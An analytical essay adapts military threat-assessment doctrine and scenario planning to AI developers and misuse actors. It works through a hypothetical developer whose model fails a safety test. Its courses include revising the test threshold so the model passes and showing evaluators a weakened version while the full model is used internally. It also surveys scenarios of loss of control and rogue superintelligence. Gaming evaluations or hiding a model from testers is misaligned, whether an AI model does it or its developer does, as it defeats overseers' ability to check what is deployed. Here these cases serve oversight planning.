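# Scenario-based threat assessment of AI developers and misuse actors: ranking courses of action by likelihood and danger

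## What it means to rank an actor's possible courses of action

Threat assessment is the practice of judging who could damage something of value, by what means and how soon. In scenario-based assessment, the analyst lists several things an actor could do next and compares them, instead of offering one forecast. Military intelligence staffs have a settled procedure for this. They list the actor's possible courses of action, meaning the distinct things it could do to reach an aim, and rank them by likelihood. The *most likely course* is the one they judge most probable of those listed. They separately identify the *most dangerous course*, which is the one that would do the most damage to what the assessment's user is trying to protect, whatever its probability. Analysts can apply the same procedure to companies that build advanced AI models and to people who might use those models to do harm.

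The standard teaching example comes from the U.S. Army's *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019), a manual for tactical commanders and their staffs. Its chapter on enemy courses of action opens with a story in which a Boer intelligence officer briefs his commander. A British lieutenant with fifty soldiers has to hold Duffer's Drift, the only crossing on the river that suits wheeled traffic. The officer lists four things the lieutenant might do, from most to least probable: leave the drift undefended until tomorrow, since he is inexperienced and won't expect an attack before then; dig in at a small enclosure just across the drift; fortify the village that overlooks it; or occupy the riverbed itself, with only a small outpost in the village. The officer admits that the last option "goes against every canon in British doctrine", but he keeps it on the list because it would be so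 dangerous to the Boers' mission. He then asks for scouts to look at the riverbed and the village.

The Army took the setting from Ernest Swinton's *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, in which the lieutenant dreams the same defence six times and carries the lessons of each dream into the next. In the sixth he chooses the riverbed. He resists the idea at first, because students of tactics choose high ground by reflex, but the riverbed gives him concealment, nearly ready-made trenches, covered paths between them, water, and an enemy out in the open. At first the attackers cannot tell how far his position stretches or how few men he has, and they waste many shells on empty stretches of river. He holds the drift until relief arrives, with 11 men killed and 15 wounded.

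So the course at the bottom of the Boer officer's list is the one that would have beaten him. Swinton chose that ending, and the Army wrote the briefing to go with it, so the story is not evidence of how often unlikely courses come up in real wars. But it shows why one ranking is not enough, because an officer who sorted only by probability and ran short of time would have cut the last course.

### The procedure

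The briefing comes from a longer process in which staffs first define the environment where they will operate, then work out how terrain, weather and civilian life affect both sides, then study the opponent's forces and habits. In the fourth step they write and rank the courses of action. The Army changed the manual in January 2021 and again in January 2024, when it renamed the process in *ATP 2-01.3 Intelligence Preparation of the Operational Environment* (2024). The 2024 changes seem to have been mostly to terminology, which is how The Lightning Press' *Previous Editions (Limited Stock)* describes what the staff-handbook publisher adopted from the new edition. The Marines have their own manual, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlespace* (2023), and joint forces have a version too, *Joint Intelligence Preparation of the Battlespace*.

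In step four, the staff first writes down the opponent's likely objectives and the end state, which is the set of conditions that would count as having achieved them. For an attack meant to destroy a force, the end state might be that the defenders can no longer mount a coordinated defence. Every later step depends on these objectives, but staffs will only rarely have the intelligence to state them as facts. The U.S. Army's *FM 34-130*, an older manual on the same process, acknowledges this and says staffs should label the objectives as assumptions and discuss them with the commander.

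The staff next assesses the opponent's capabilities, starting with the jobs somebody must do for the aim to succeed. One element performs the action itself, and others make it possible, for instance by pinning down forces that might interfere or by keeping watch. The staff then looks for the means to do each job, which vary a great deal. An infantry platoon with thermal sensors might provide security in one place, and a civilian with a mobile phone at a third-floor window might provide it in another. An analyst who started from the equipment would probably look for the platoon, fail to find it, and wrongly conclude that the opponent had no security.

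Then the staff assembles the full set of courses. The U.S. Army's older manual is more helpful here than its successor, because it directs the staff to draw on separate pools:

- courses that the opponent's own doctrine would recommend in this situation;
- courses that would seriously affect the user's mission, even if that doctrine would call them infeasible or second-rate, including indirect or "wildcard" moves;
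- courses that recent activity hints at, with every possible explanation of that activity considered.

The staff works through each pool separately, so that ideas from one don't crowd out another, then merges the pools and removes duplicates and anything the opponent cannot do. The manual suggests that wildcards can come from audacity and desperation, but also from ignorance of military art, immature decision-making and bureaucratic inefficiency. It warns that staffs that predict a single course have often been surprised. It also warns against padding the list with bogus options to make it look full.

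The staff then evaluates the courses by comparing them with one another and numbering them from most likely (1) to least likely. It starts by presuming that an opponent will prefer the course that offers the greatest advantage for the least risk, but remembers that some opponents accept risk when they want something badly enough. It also has to allow for deception, since an opponent may make a show of the best course and carry out the second or third best. The staff separately marks one course as the most dangerous, which depends largely on the user's own plan.

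How much detail each course gets depends on how much time the staff has. A fully developed course has a written statement and a sketch of where the opponent's forces would be at the critical moment. The staff mentally plays the course through to success or failure and notes which assets the opponent could not do without. Military planners use that list to choose what to attack, and civilian analysts can use it to identify where a course might stall.

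The last step is to identify collection needs. The opponent hasn't acted yet, so nobody can know which course he will take, but the staff can decide which observable signs, or indicators, would distinguish one course from another and where to look for them. The Boer officer's request for scouts is a small example of this step. He wants them to watch the riverbed and the village because the possible courses would look different there.

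### Tests for a valid course

A course of action must pass five tests to be listed. Military staffs apply the same tests to their own side's plans, and the Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* defines them briefly. A course is *feasible* if the actor can carry it out with the time, space and resources available, *suitable* if it achieves the actor's purpose, and *acceptable* if it is worth what the actor would give up for it. It is *distinguishable* if it differs from the other courses, and *complete* if it covers all the tasks involved.

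Some of these criteria are harder to apply to someone else's courses of action. Acceptability has to mean acceptable to the actor, and the analyst may have a poor idea of what the actor would give up. It is also easy to dismiss a course as infeasible too soon. The U.S. Army's older manual tells staffs to pause before dismissing an opponent who seems to lack the means, and to ask what radical steps he might take to create the conditions he needs. Distinguishability also takes judgement, but if two courses wouldn't affect the user differently, they are probably variations of one course.

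A course of action is complete if the staff can answer six questions about it: who would carry it out (including any outside supporters), what type of action it is, when it could begin at the earliest, where it would happen, how the actor would do it, and why. The older manual left out "who", which mattered less when the opponent was a known army across a known border.

The U.S. Army manual gives the five tests in that form in its chapter on courses of action, but its opening chapter replaces completeness with consistency with the opponent's doctrine or patterns of operation. Holding the riverbed would fail that test, so the officer at Duffer's Drift would have had to strike it off. The older manual also includes the consistency test, but adds that staffs should not overlook an opponent who breaks his own doctrine to achieve surprise. It is sensible to treat an actor's habits as evidence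 about how probable a course is, rather than as a reason to leave it off the list.

### Why the plan faces the likely course

A staff rarely has time to develop all of an opponent's possible courses of action fully, so the U.S. Army requires them to develop at least the most likely one and the most dangerous one. The commander then approves a plan optimised against the most likely course, with contingency options in case the opponent takes another.

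The manual has little to say in defence of this rule, but the reasoning is not hard to reconstruct. A commander has a limited force. If he arranges all of it against the worst case, he is badly placed for what the enemy will probably do, and he goes on paying that price for as long as the worst case fails to appear. If he ignores the worst case, he may lose everything on the one occasion when it comes. A full plan for the likely course plus a smaller reserve for the dangerous one is a compromise between the two mistakes. (Sometimes a single course is both the most likely and the most dangerous, and then there is no conflict to settle.)

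But the compromise works only if the reserve is strong enough to prevent or at least limit the loss, and the commander finds out in time to switch. At Duffer's Drift, scouts could provide that information within hours. When the damage comes before any sign of it, a contingency plan is much less useful, and there is a stronger case for building the main plan around the dangerous course.

### Capability, intention and threat

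An actor's *capability* is what it can do with its present means, and its *intention* is what it has decided or wishes to do. The U.S. Army's older manual gives some good examples of capability statements: protesters can block traffic at no more than seven intersections, an enemy can have a prepared defence ready by 14 May, and insurgents will have the manpower for an offensive once the harvest is in. These statements are useful mostly because each gives a limit or a date.

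Intentions are harder to see than capabilities, and they can change faster. Swinton's lieutenant could have held the riverbed from the moment he arrived, but he decided to do so only during a walk up a hill, against his own training. A Boer observer could not have inferred that decision from the lieutenant's equipment.

The Army uses *threat* to mean the opponent himself, any enemy or adversary in the area. Elsewhere, people often use it to mean the capability and intention to do harm. Neither meaning suits AI developers, organisations such as OpenAI or Anthropic that train and release advanced AI models. A company that releases a flawed model intends to sell a product, and any harm is a side effect. A broader definition works better. An actor poses a threat if it is capable of a course of action that would damage what the user protects and might choose it, whether or not it wants the damage.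 This weakens the objection that companies are not enemies.

The doctrine leaves room for such actors. In the older manual, the U.S. Army recognises that an opponent's aims may not interfere with the user's mission, and tells staffs to list a course of action that would help the user if there are signs that the opponent might take it. The later manual covers guerrillas, criminals and other irregular groups. In it, the Army warns that military vocabulary can bias the analysis, so staffs may have to set aside words like "commander" and "mission" and find new criteria for each kind of actor. That advice applies at least as strongly to a technology company. However, the Army wrote the manual for activities outside the United States, and notes in the preface that further oversight rules apply to intelligence work inside the country or against U.S. persons and groups. Because of these legal limits,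 an American agency could not simply apply the procedure to an American developer.

Such an assessment might cover developers and misuse actors, which are people, groups or states that deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can also act outside their instructions. An analyst can list what such an agent might do next, but it is much less clear what would count as its intention.

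The users of these assessments also differ. A government has to decide whether to legislate or intervene. A state-backed AI institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, has to choose which models to test and what to test them for. A laboratory has to guess how misuse actors and rival laboratories will behave, while others rank its own possible courses of action. Independent researchers can attempt any of these assessments, usually with less access than the other groups.

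### A developer with a failed test

Suppose a developer's flagship model fails an internal safety test a month before release. The developer can (A) delay, (B) release to vetted customers only, (C) release to everyone on schedule after revising the test's threshold, or (D) withhold the model from the public but use it widely inside the company. For every course, the "who" is the developer's leadership and whoever must sign off a release. The table lists the answers to the other questions for each course.

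| Course | When, at the earliest | Where: who gets to use the model | How | Why: an aim it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Delay | Immediately | Only the staff repairing and testing it | Engineers retrain the model or add safeguards, then repeat the test | Avoiding a harmful release |
| B. Vetted customers only | The planned release date | Outside organisations that pass a check | The company screens applicants and monitors their use | Earning some revenue with less exposure |
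| C. Release to all, threshold revised | The planned release date | Anyone | Managers set a new pass mark that the model meets | Keeping the launch date and the market |
| D. Internal use only | Immediately | Employees across the company | Managers open access internally and cancel the public launch | Speeding up the company's own research |

The five tests are useful even for a list this short. For example, A and D could fail the distinguishability test, because a developer that delays its release could keep using the model internally in the meantime, and the two courses would then be hard to tell apart. The definition of A therefore has to state explicitly that wide internal use also waits until the model passes a test. A limited release in the first month that widens to everyone in the third is B with a follow-on, which soldiers call a sequel, rather than a fifth course.

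In Course C, managers might revise a threshold because it was badly set and failed safe models, or because it blocks a launch they want. We treat both cases as a single course because the act and its immediate effect on the public are the same. But the developer would probably respond very differently to the next failed test depending on which motive it had.

Feasibility matters most for B, because a company with no system for vetting customers may not be able to build one in a month. In keeping with the older manual's advice, though, the analyst should first ask whether the company could hire someone else to do the vetting. Acceptability matters for A, and depends on how long a delay the developer can tolerate.

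Suitability is the test most likely to go wrong, because it depends on the aim the analyst assumes. If the analyst decides at the outset that the developer wants revenue from the launch, D fails the test because it brings in no launch revenue. The analyst then removes it from the list, and later readers never learn that it was an option. But if the developer cares more about using the model to speed up its next one, D is the course that serves its aim best. Analysts can guard against this error by writing down more than one plausible aim before testing any course.

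An AI institute with a single testing team free that month could use the list to plan the team's work. If it judged B the most likely course and D the most dangerous, and followed the Army's rule, it would book most of the team's time for examining the model as vetted customers would receive it. It would also make some provision for D, perhaps a standing agreement that lets its testers into the company at short notice. Because D involves no public launch that would alert the institute, it would also need a way to learn about internal use.

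The developer could also do things outside these four courses, such as scrapping the model or selling it to another firm. An analyst who considered desperation or bureaucratic confusion might think of stranger possibilities. The "most likely" course is therefore only the most likely of those listed.

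## Building the list of courses with scenarios

Any course missing from the list will also be missing from every later step, and an analyst who follows the Army's advice on wildcards still has to think of the examples. Scenario planning is a more systematic way to find them. A *scenario* is a causal account of how events could unfold, not a prediction. The analyst describes one or more futures and then asks what the actor would do in each.

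A scenario describes a whole situation with many actors, so the analyst has to extract the courses of action from it. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios written for policymakers by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contains a good example. In one story a fictional company, OmniAI, has always published its model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a model on their own machines. In late 2027 it builds a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities. OmniAI still publishes the weights, with guardrails meant to survive retraining by outsiders, but withholds the software that turns the model into a reliable agent. A research collective breaks the guardrails in December. The story adds partial release to the list of courses and suggests how it could fail. Without the story, someone listing what such a company might do would probably include only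 publishing and not publishing.

### Crossing two uncertainties

The simplest procedure produces four futures. The planner starts with a question and a date, lists the forces that could affect the answer, and rates each force for importance and uncertainty. Forces that are important and certain go into every future as background. The planner then picks two forces that are important, uncertain, and able to vary independently, and gives each two opposite values. Each of the four combinations is a future. For each one, the planner writes a short history of how the world got there, checks that the history is consistent, and asks what each actor would do in that future.

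For the developer whose flagship model has failed a safety test, the two uncertainties might be whether a rival launches first and whether a regulator learns of the failure. If a rival launches and no regulator knows, the developer has a strong reason to revise the threshold and little to fear from doing so. If no rival launches and the regulator knows, delay does the developer little harm. The developer's choice is harder to work out if a rival launches and the regulator knows, because the developer wants to launch but can't do it quietly. It might ask the regulator to approve a limited release, so that they share the responsibility.

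The drawback is that a two-axis grid leaves out every other factor. The Centre for Future Generations presents its scenarios on such a grid, with fast or gradual progress on one axis and centralised or decentralised development on the other. But it has five scenarios for the grid's four cells, and the work behind them used nine factors.

### Listing factors and striking out combinations

*Morphological analysis* can handle more than two uncertainties. The analyst lists the factors that matter and the values each could take, forms every combination, and removes the inconsistent ones. Usually too many combinations remain to read, so the analyst groups similar ones and writes a scenario for each group.

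To build its AI scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could change a major decision about AI and cut them to nine. It dropped factors that mostly worked through another factor (a public backlash matters because it makes a treaty more likely) and factors that mostly followed from another (job losses depend on how capable AI agents are). It gave each of the nine a yes-or-no definition, usually with a number in it. For example, "Automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. The nine factors give 2⁹, or 512, combinations.

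To avoid evaluating 512 futures one at a time, the team looked for pairs and triplets of values to exclude. Excluding one pair removes a quarter of all the combinations, and excluding one triplet removes an eighth. The Centre describes excluding three pairs and a triplet, which together would cut the 512 combinations to 210. The team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories, merging any whose differences wouldn't change a decision.

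Some of the exclusions are debatable. The excluded triplet combined a developer at least a year ahead of everyone else, an American lead over China of less than a year, and no international agreement. These conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American, but they could all hold if it is Chinese. The team also ruled out a US–China arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that governments wouldn't otherwise make AI a security priority. But governments could race because they expect automated research to arrive.

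The team also left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, explaining that this was "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is reasonable for a policy exercise but would be a bad choice for a threat list, because anyone who later ranked the remaining futures by likelihood wouldn't know that a fairly likely one was missing. Analysts should note beside each deletion whether the combination is impossible, implausible or uninteresting, and restore the implausible ones if the evidence changes.

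### Starting from the failure

In a *pre-mortem*, a team assumes that the bad outcome has already happened and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique as a check on project plans. The leader tells the team to suppose that the plan has failed badly, and everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons. The members then take turns reading out their reasons until the lists run out, and the team fixes what it can in the plan. Writing before talking makes people less likely to settle on the senior person's theory, and assuming failure lets them doubt the plan without looking disloyal.

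In threat assessment, a pre-mortem starts by supposing that the failure the user wants to avoid has already happened. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center have applied the technique to AI misuse. A government testing institute might suppose that a year from now a model it examined has helped somebody do serious harm. One member of the team writes that they tested a different version from the one customers received. Another writes that a thief took the model while its developer was still repairing it. Theft isn't a course open to the developer, so the team has found an actor it had forgotten. A pre-mortem is quick and helps find dangerous courses, but it doesn't help find the most likely course when that course is harmless.

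### A fifth course for the developer

The developer with the failed test had four courses: (A) delay, (B) release to vetted customers, (C) release to everyone with a revised threshold, and (D) use the model only inside the company. The analyst finds what this list left out through a small morphological analysis, which breaks the four courses into the choices they contain.

| Factor | Possible values |
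|---|---|
| What outsiders get | Nothing; the full model; a weakened version |
| Which outsiders get it | Vetted customers; anyone |
| Which employees use the full model | Only those repairing and testing it; everyone |
| What happens to the test's threshold | Managers keep it; managers revise it |

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. Four are duplicates, because if outsiders get nothing, it doesn't matter which outsiders they are. The analyst can set aside four more in which customers get the full model but most employees can't use it, and another six in which managers revise the threshold unnecessarily, because they release either nothing or a weakened version that would pass anyway. The analyst keeps a note of these ten, because none is strictly impossible. Of the ten combinations left, four are the original courses, assuming that employees in B and C can use whatever customers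 can.

One of the six new combinations is plain defiance, where the company releases the full model to everyone, keeps the threshold and ignores the failure. Another is less obvious and probably more useful to the institute:

**E. The developer releases a weakened version to everyone on the planned date and gives all its employees the full model.** Engineers weaken the public version by blocking the kind of request that caused the failure. The developer could be aiming to keep the launch date and the market while speeding up its own research.

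The original list missed E because every course on it assumed a single model going to a single group of people. E is feasible if the engineers can weaken the model within a month. Outsiders could get a hint of D from the cancelled launch, but E would look to them like an ordinary successful launch. An institute that asked to test "the model" might receive the public version, pass it, and learn nothing about the version the company uses internally. The institute's standing agreement with the company would need to name the full model. E may also be more likely than D, since the company gives up much less.

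### How researchers built their AI scenarios

The published AI scenario sets differ in how their authors chose what to include, and this affects what an analyst can take from them.

The Centre for Future Generations ended up with five scenarios, each with two endings:

- In *Plateau*, AI hits technical limits. It ends either in a "bright winter" of cheap, useful tools or in "decentralised mayhem", the OmniAI story.
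- In *Big AI*, a few companies dominate. Digital workers drive growth in one ending, and in the other the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge.
- In *Diplomacy*, a major AI incident slows development. A licensing system follows in one ending and an unstable pause in the other.
- *Arms Race* ends in open conflict or in a long standoff between blocs.
- In *Takeoff*, AI research speeds itself up. The team revised one ending late in the work to include more rival developers, after Chinese companies released competitive open models.

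The paired endings are useful because they share a history up to some event. In Plateau, that event is a huge training run in 2027, which disappoints in one ending and works in the other. An analyst could watch for that kind of event as an indicator.

*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports on a one-day workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives attended. The organisers combined five rates of progress with two levels of human control and three patterns of competition (many leading developers, two, or one), then chose five of the 30 resulting combinations. In *AI Stall*, capabilities barely improve by 2030. In *Precarious Precipice*,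 advanced systems fall just short of human-level AI. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Rivals each control a superintelligence in *Hypercompetition*, a single actor controls one in *Hyperpower*, and nobody controls it in *Rogue Superintelligence*.

They favoured extreme scenarios because they considered them more challenging and more neglected. They skipped human-level AI because they expected it to give way to superintelligence almost at once. They included superintelligence under human control, even though they thought such control highly unlikely, because some companies are aiming for it. That last choice is sound practice when assessing developers, because a company can act on a plan that won't work, and the attempt still affects everyone else.

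*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. It comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that favours a worldwide halt to advanced AI development. In one scenario, countries build the means to shut down dangerous AI projects and then halt them. In another, the US government runs a national project to build superintelligence before its rivals. In a third, it leaves companies mostly alone. In the last, great powers hold each other back by threatening sabotage. The team rated each scenario on four risks.

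| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship, become permanent. The table rates danger, and the team says its ratings follow mainly from its own descriptions of the scenarios. The halt gets the best ratings, but the team that rated it also prefers it. The team also seems to have rated a halt that works, so the table doesn't show how much harm a failed attempt would do.

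Researchers can also collect scenarios that other people have written. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this for loss of control, meaning cases where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They read 130 works and kept passages that gave a causal story, fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control, and were concrete enough to price. Forty scenarios met the first two criteria, and 12 of those also met the third. Of the 12, four end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in failures of critical infrastructure. The other four involve war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and human manipulation, with one scenario for each.

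They placed the twelve scenarios on a chart of severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) against persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). But they used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes, so the chart ranks the scenarios on a single scale. That scale is logarithmic, with about $550 trillion set at 100. The least damaging scenario, at roughly $30 billion, scores about 71, although its damage is smaller by a factor of about 18,000.

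Even the cheapest scenario costs about twenty times the $1.4 billion they used as the threshold for a national-level event. The twelve scenarios leave out smaller failures, as well as larger ones that nobody has described concretely. Extinction is also unusually easy to price, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge, which may explain why it makes up a third of the list. A list drawn from the literature reflects what people have chosen to write about, so it's a poor guide to what happens most often.

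None of these four sets of scenarios includes numerical probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted readers to think about each possibility and the decisions leading to it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set aside what is most likely and consider what they would do if a scenario came true. Stix and colleagues decline to estimate how likely any particular scenario is, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes likelihood only in phrases such as "likely in the short-term".

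But these scenario sets still include judgements of likelihood. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a stall unlikely, and argue that even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would oblige governments to prepare. Stix and colleagues argue that society will very probably face a loss-of-control threat eventually. An analyst who borrows a scenario from these sets should treat its inclusion as a sign that its authors found it important, and estimate its likelihood separately.

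### *AI 2027* and its grades

Most scenarios are too vague for anyone to mark them right or wrong, but *AI 2027* includes dated figures that its writers could check. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published this single detailed story in April 2025, drawing on trends, wargames and expert feedback. In it, AI systems take over coding and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year.

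In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 they estimated overall progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions, such as coding agents that work more like employees, to be on pace.

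The individual results vary a lot. The story predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. The length of coding task that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central version of the authors' forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace in the originally published graph, which contained an error. So even when a prediction has numbers and dates, its grade depends on which version is used.

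By November the estimates had changed again. After studying Anthropic's internal research, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

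Caution is warranted because the people who wrote the scenario are grading their own work, and the November comparison rests on one company's data. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had redacted a lot and accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check.

The story stayed fixed while its authors' forecasts moved in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier model had. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The story never matched the team's median. Kokotajlo has said that their timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published it, as the Croatian news site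 tportal reported in *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, although they had presented 2027 as the most likely year. Both claims can be true. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% thinly over later years, 2027 is the most likely single year, but a later date is still four times as likely.

The November revision is also evidence in favour of writing scenarios. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the authors' model-based forecasts had put the probability of a speed-up this large by November at under 4%. If METR is roughly right, the authors' scenario included a possibility that their model had nearly ruled out.

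### Why a good story misleads

The main objection to scenarios is that they distort the probabilities people give afterwards. Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable, because the probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A, and the second number can't be more than one. A story with eight steps, each 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, has about a 17% chance of coming true in full. But people often judge a story to be more probable when it has more detail.

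Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, and the forecasters seem to have judged how coherent the story was.

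Imagining an outcome can also make it seem likelier, even with no added detail. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked people before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated a Carter victory likelier than those who imagined Ford winning did. Analysts who spend a week writing about one course may come to see it as likelier for the same reason, since they imagine it for much longer.

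Working through scenarios can distort experts' estimates too. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) had specialists consider branching scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. They raised their estimates for so many branches that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Flexible thinkers, who were generally the better forecasters in his research, inflated their estimates more than people committed to one big idea, probably because they found it easier to imagine how each scenario could happen.

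Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in the Brookings Institution paper *The Rise of the Futurists*, applied this psychology to AI scenarios in security policy. They warn that officials given several scenarios tend to anchor on one, and that frightening scenarios lead people to treat possible events as probable. They also report Nancy Kanwisher's argument about nuclear planning. In 1960, about 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military, began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it encouraged the government to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made accidental war more likely. The response to one dangerous course thus raised the probability of another, which is a more serious problem than a wrong estimate in the list.

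Montgomery and Nelson think that working through fictional futures deliberately is better than letting familiar ones shape judgement unnoticed. One of their remedies is a "minimal rewrite of the future" without heroic assumptions about technology. In 2020, the assumptions they ruled out included machine learning approaches that didn't yet exist. But applied strictly, that rule would have removed many courses that AI developers have since taken. The Army's test of consistency with an opponent's doctrine has the same flaw.

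The Army's procedure guarantees a full write-up only for the most likely and most dangerous courses. If detail makes a course feel more probable, these write-ups can reinforce the initial judgment of which course is most likely, and make the most dangerous course seem likely too. Analysts can guard against this by estimating the probability of every course from a one-sentence statement before anyone writes the long version. They can also check that the probabilities for the whole list, including an entry for "something else", add up to 100%.

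The experiments show that scenarios raise people's estimates. Whether the raised estimates are too high depends on where people started, which the experiments don't settle. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. It found that superforecasters, who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. If an analyst's estimate starts too low, a vivid scenario might move it closer to the truth, but only by luck.

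### Preparing decisions

Planners who use scenarios reply that they are testing whether a plan would work in several different futures, not forecasting which one will happen. Montgomery and Nelson cite a case where this worked, a 2001 exercise called Dark Winter in which officials played through a fictional smallpox attack. The officials discovered that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients, that state and federal authorities would clash, and that few policy responses were available. Those findings would apply to many outbreaks, however likely or unlikely that particular attack was.

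The reply is convincing when the preparation takes little effort or helps in most of the futures. The testing institute doesn't need the probability of course E to write "the full model" into its agreement with the developer, since adding the words takes almost no effort. It does need something like a probability to decide how to use its one testing team, because each month spent on the internal model leaves less time to test what customers will receive. If a planner refuses to give probabilities for that kind of choice, readers have to supply their own, probably from whichever story was most vivid. It would be better to use the scenarios first to fill the list, then estimate the probabilities separately, for instance by pairing the scenarios with the kind of loss figures insurers use.

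## Structured techniques for comparing explanations

An analyst with a full list of courses can still misread the evidence about them. Suppose the testing institute's analyst suspects that the developer with the failed safety test will delay its release, and then hears that the company has hired more people to evaluate its models. The analyst could mistake this news for confirmation. It does little to distinguish a delay from a limited release, because a company preparing a limited release would probably hire evaluators too. Intelligence services try to catch such mistakes with *structured analytic techniques*, which are written, step-by-step procedures meant to expose and check an analyst's reasoning.

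### Why intelligence services adopted them

Many of the ideas behind these techniques come from Heuer, who wrote a series of articles for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) republished those articles, which explain what psychologists had learned about how people judge incomplete and ambiguous information. Heuer was particularly worried about *satisficing*, which means accepting the first answer that seems good enough. An analyst who satisfices picks the answer that intuitively seems most likely and stops looking if the evidence supports it. The analyst then never finds out that most of that evidence would usually support other answers as well.

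The techniques became official policy after American agencies failed to prevent the September 11 attacks and then wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Congress required their use in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The commission that investigated the Iraq failure found analysts "too wedded to their assumptions" (quoted in a RAND report on how the agencies' analysts work). The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) is a short handbook of techniques for dealing with what it calls the "mind-set" challenge. About a third of the 80 analysts who answered a survey at one US agency said they never used the techniques.

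One simple technique is the *key assumptions check*. Analysts write down their current conclusion and every premise that has to be true for it to hold, then ask why they believe each premise and what would make it false. If the institute expects the developer to release its model to vetted customers only, it is assuming that the developer can vet customers within a month and that the managers who decide on the release have seen the test result. The second premise is easy to overlook. If it is false, the developer might release the full model on schedule without revising any threshold, because nobody senior knew there was a problem.

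In *devil's advocacy*, one person builds the best possible case against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe it. The Vatican created the role in 1587 to argue against each candidate for sainthood, according to *Smart Savvy Insightful Analytic Tradecraft to Enable Homeland Security*. At the institute, a devil's advocate might have to argue that the developer will revise the threshold and release to everyone. The exercise takes few resources, but colleagues may find it easy to ignore someone they know is playing a part.

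*Red teaming* came from the military, where one group plays the opponent. An intelligence red team tries to reason as the actor would, with the actor's information, pressures and habits. For the developer, the team could write the memo that the chief executive would read on the morning after the failed test, and then write the reply. (In the AI industry, "red teaming" usually means attacking a model to find its flaws, which is a different exercise.)

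### Analysis of competing hypotheses

All three techniques challenge a conclusion the analyst already holds. *Analysis of competing hypotheses*, or ACH, is meant to be used earlier, to keep the analyst from favoring one conclusion from the start. Heuer uses "hypothesis" for any possible explanation or outcome, so each of the developer's four original courses of action can be a hypothesis.

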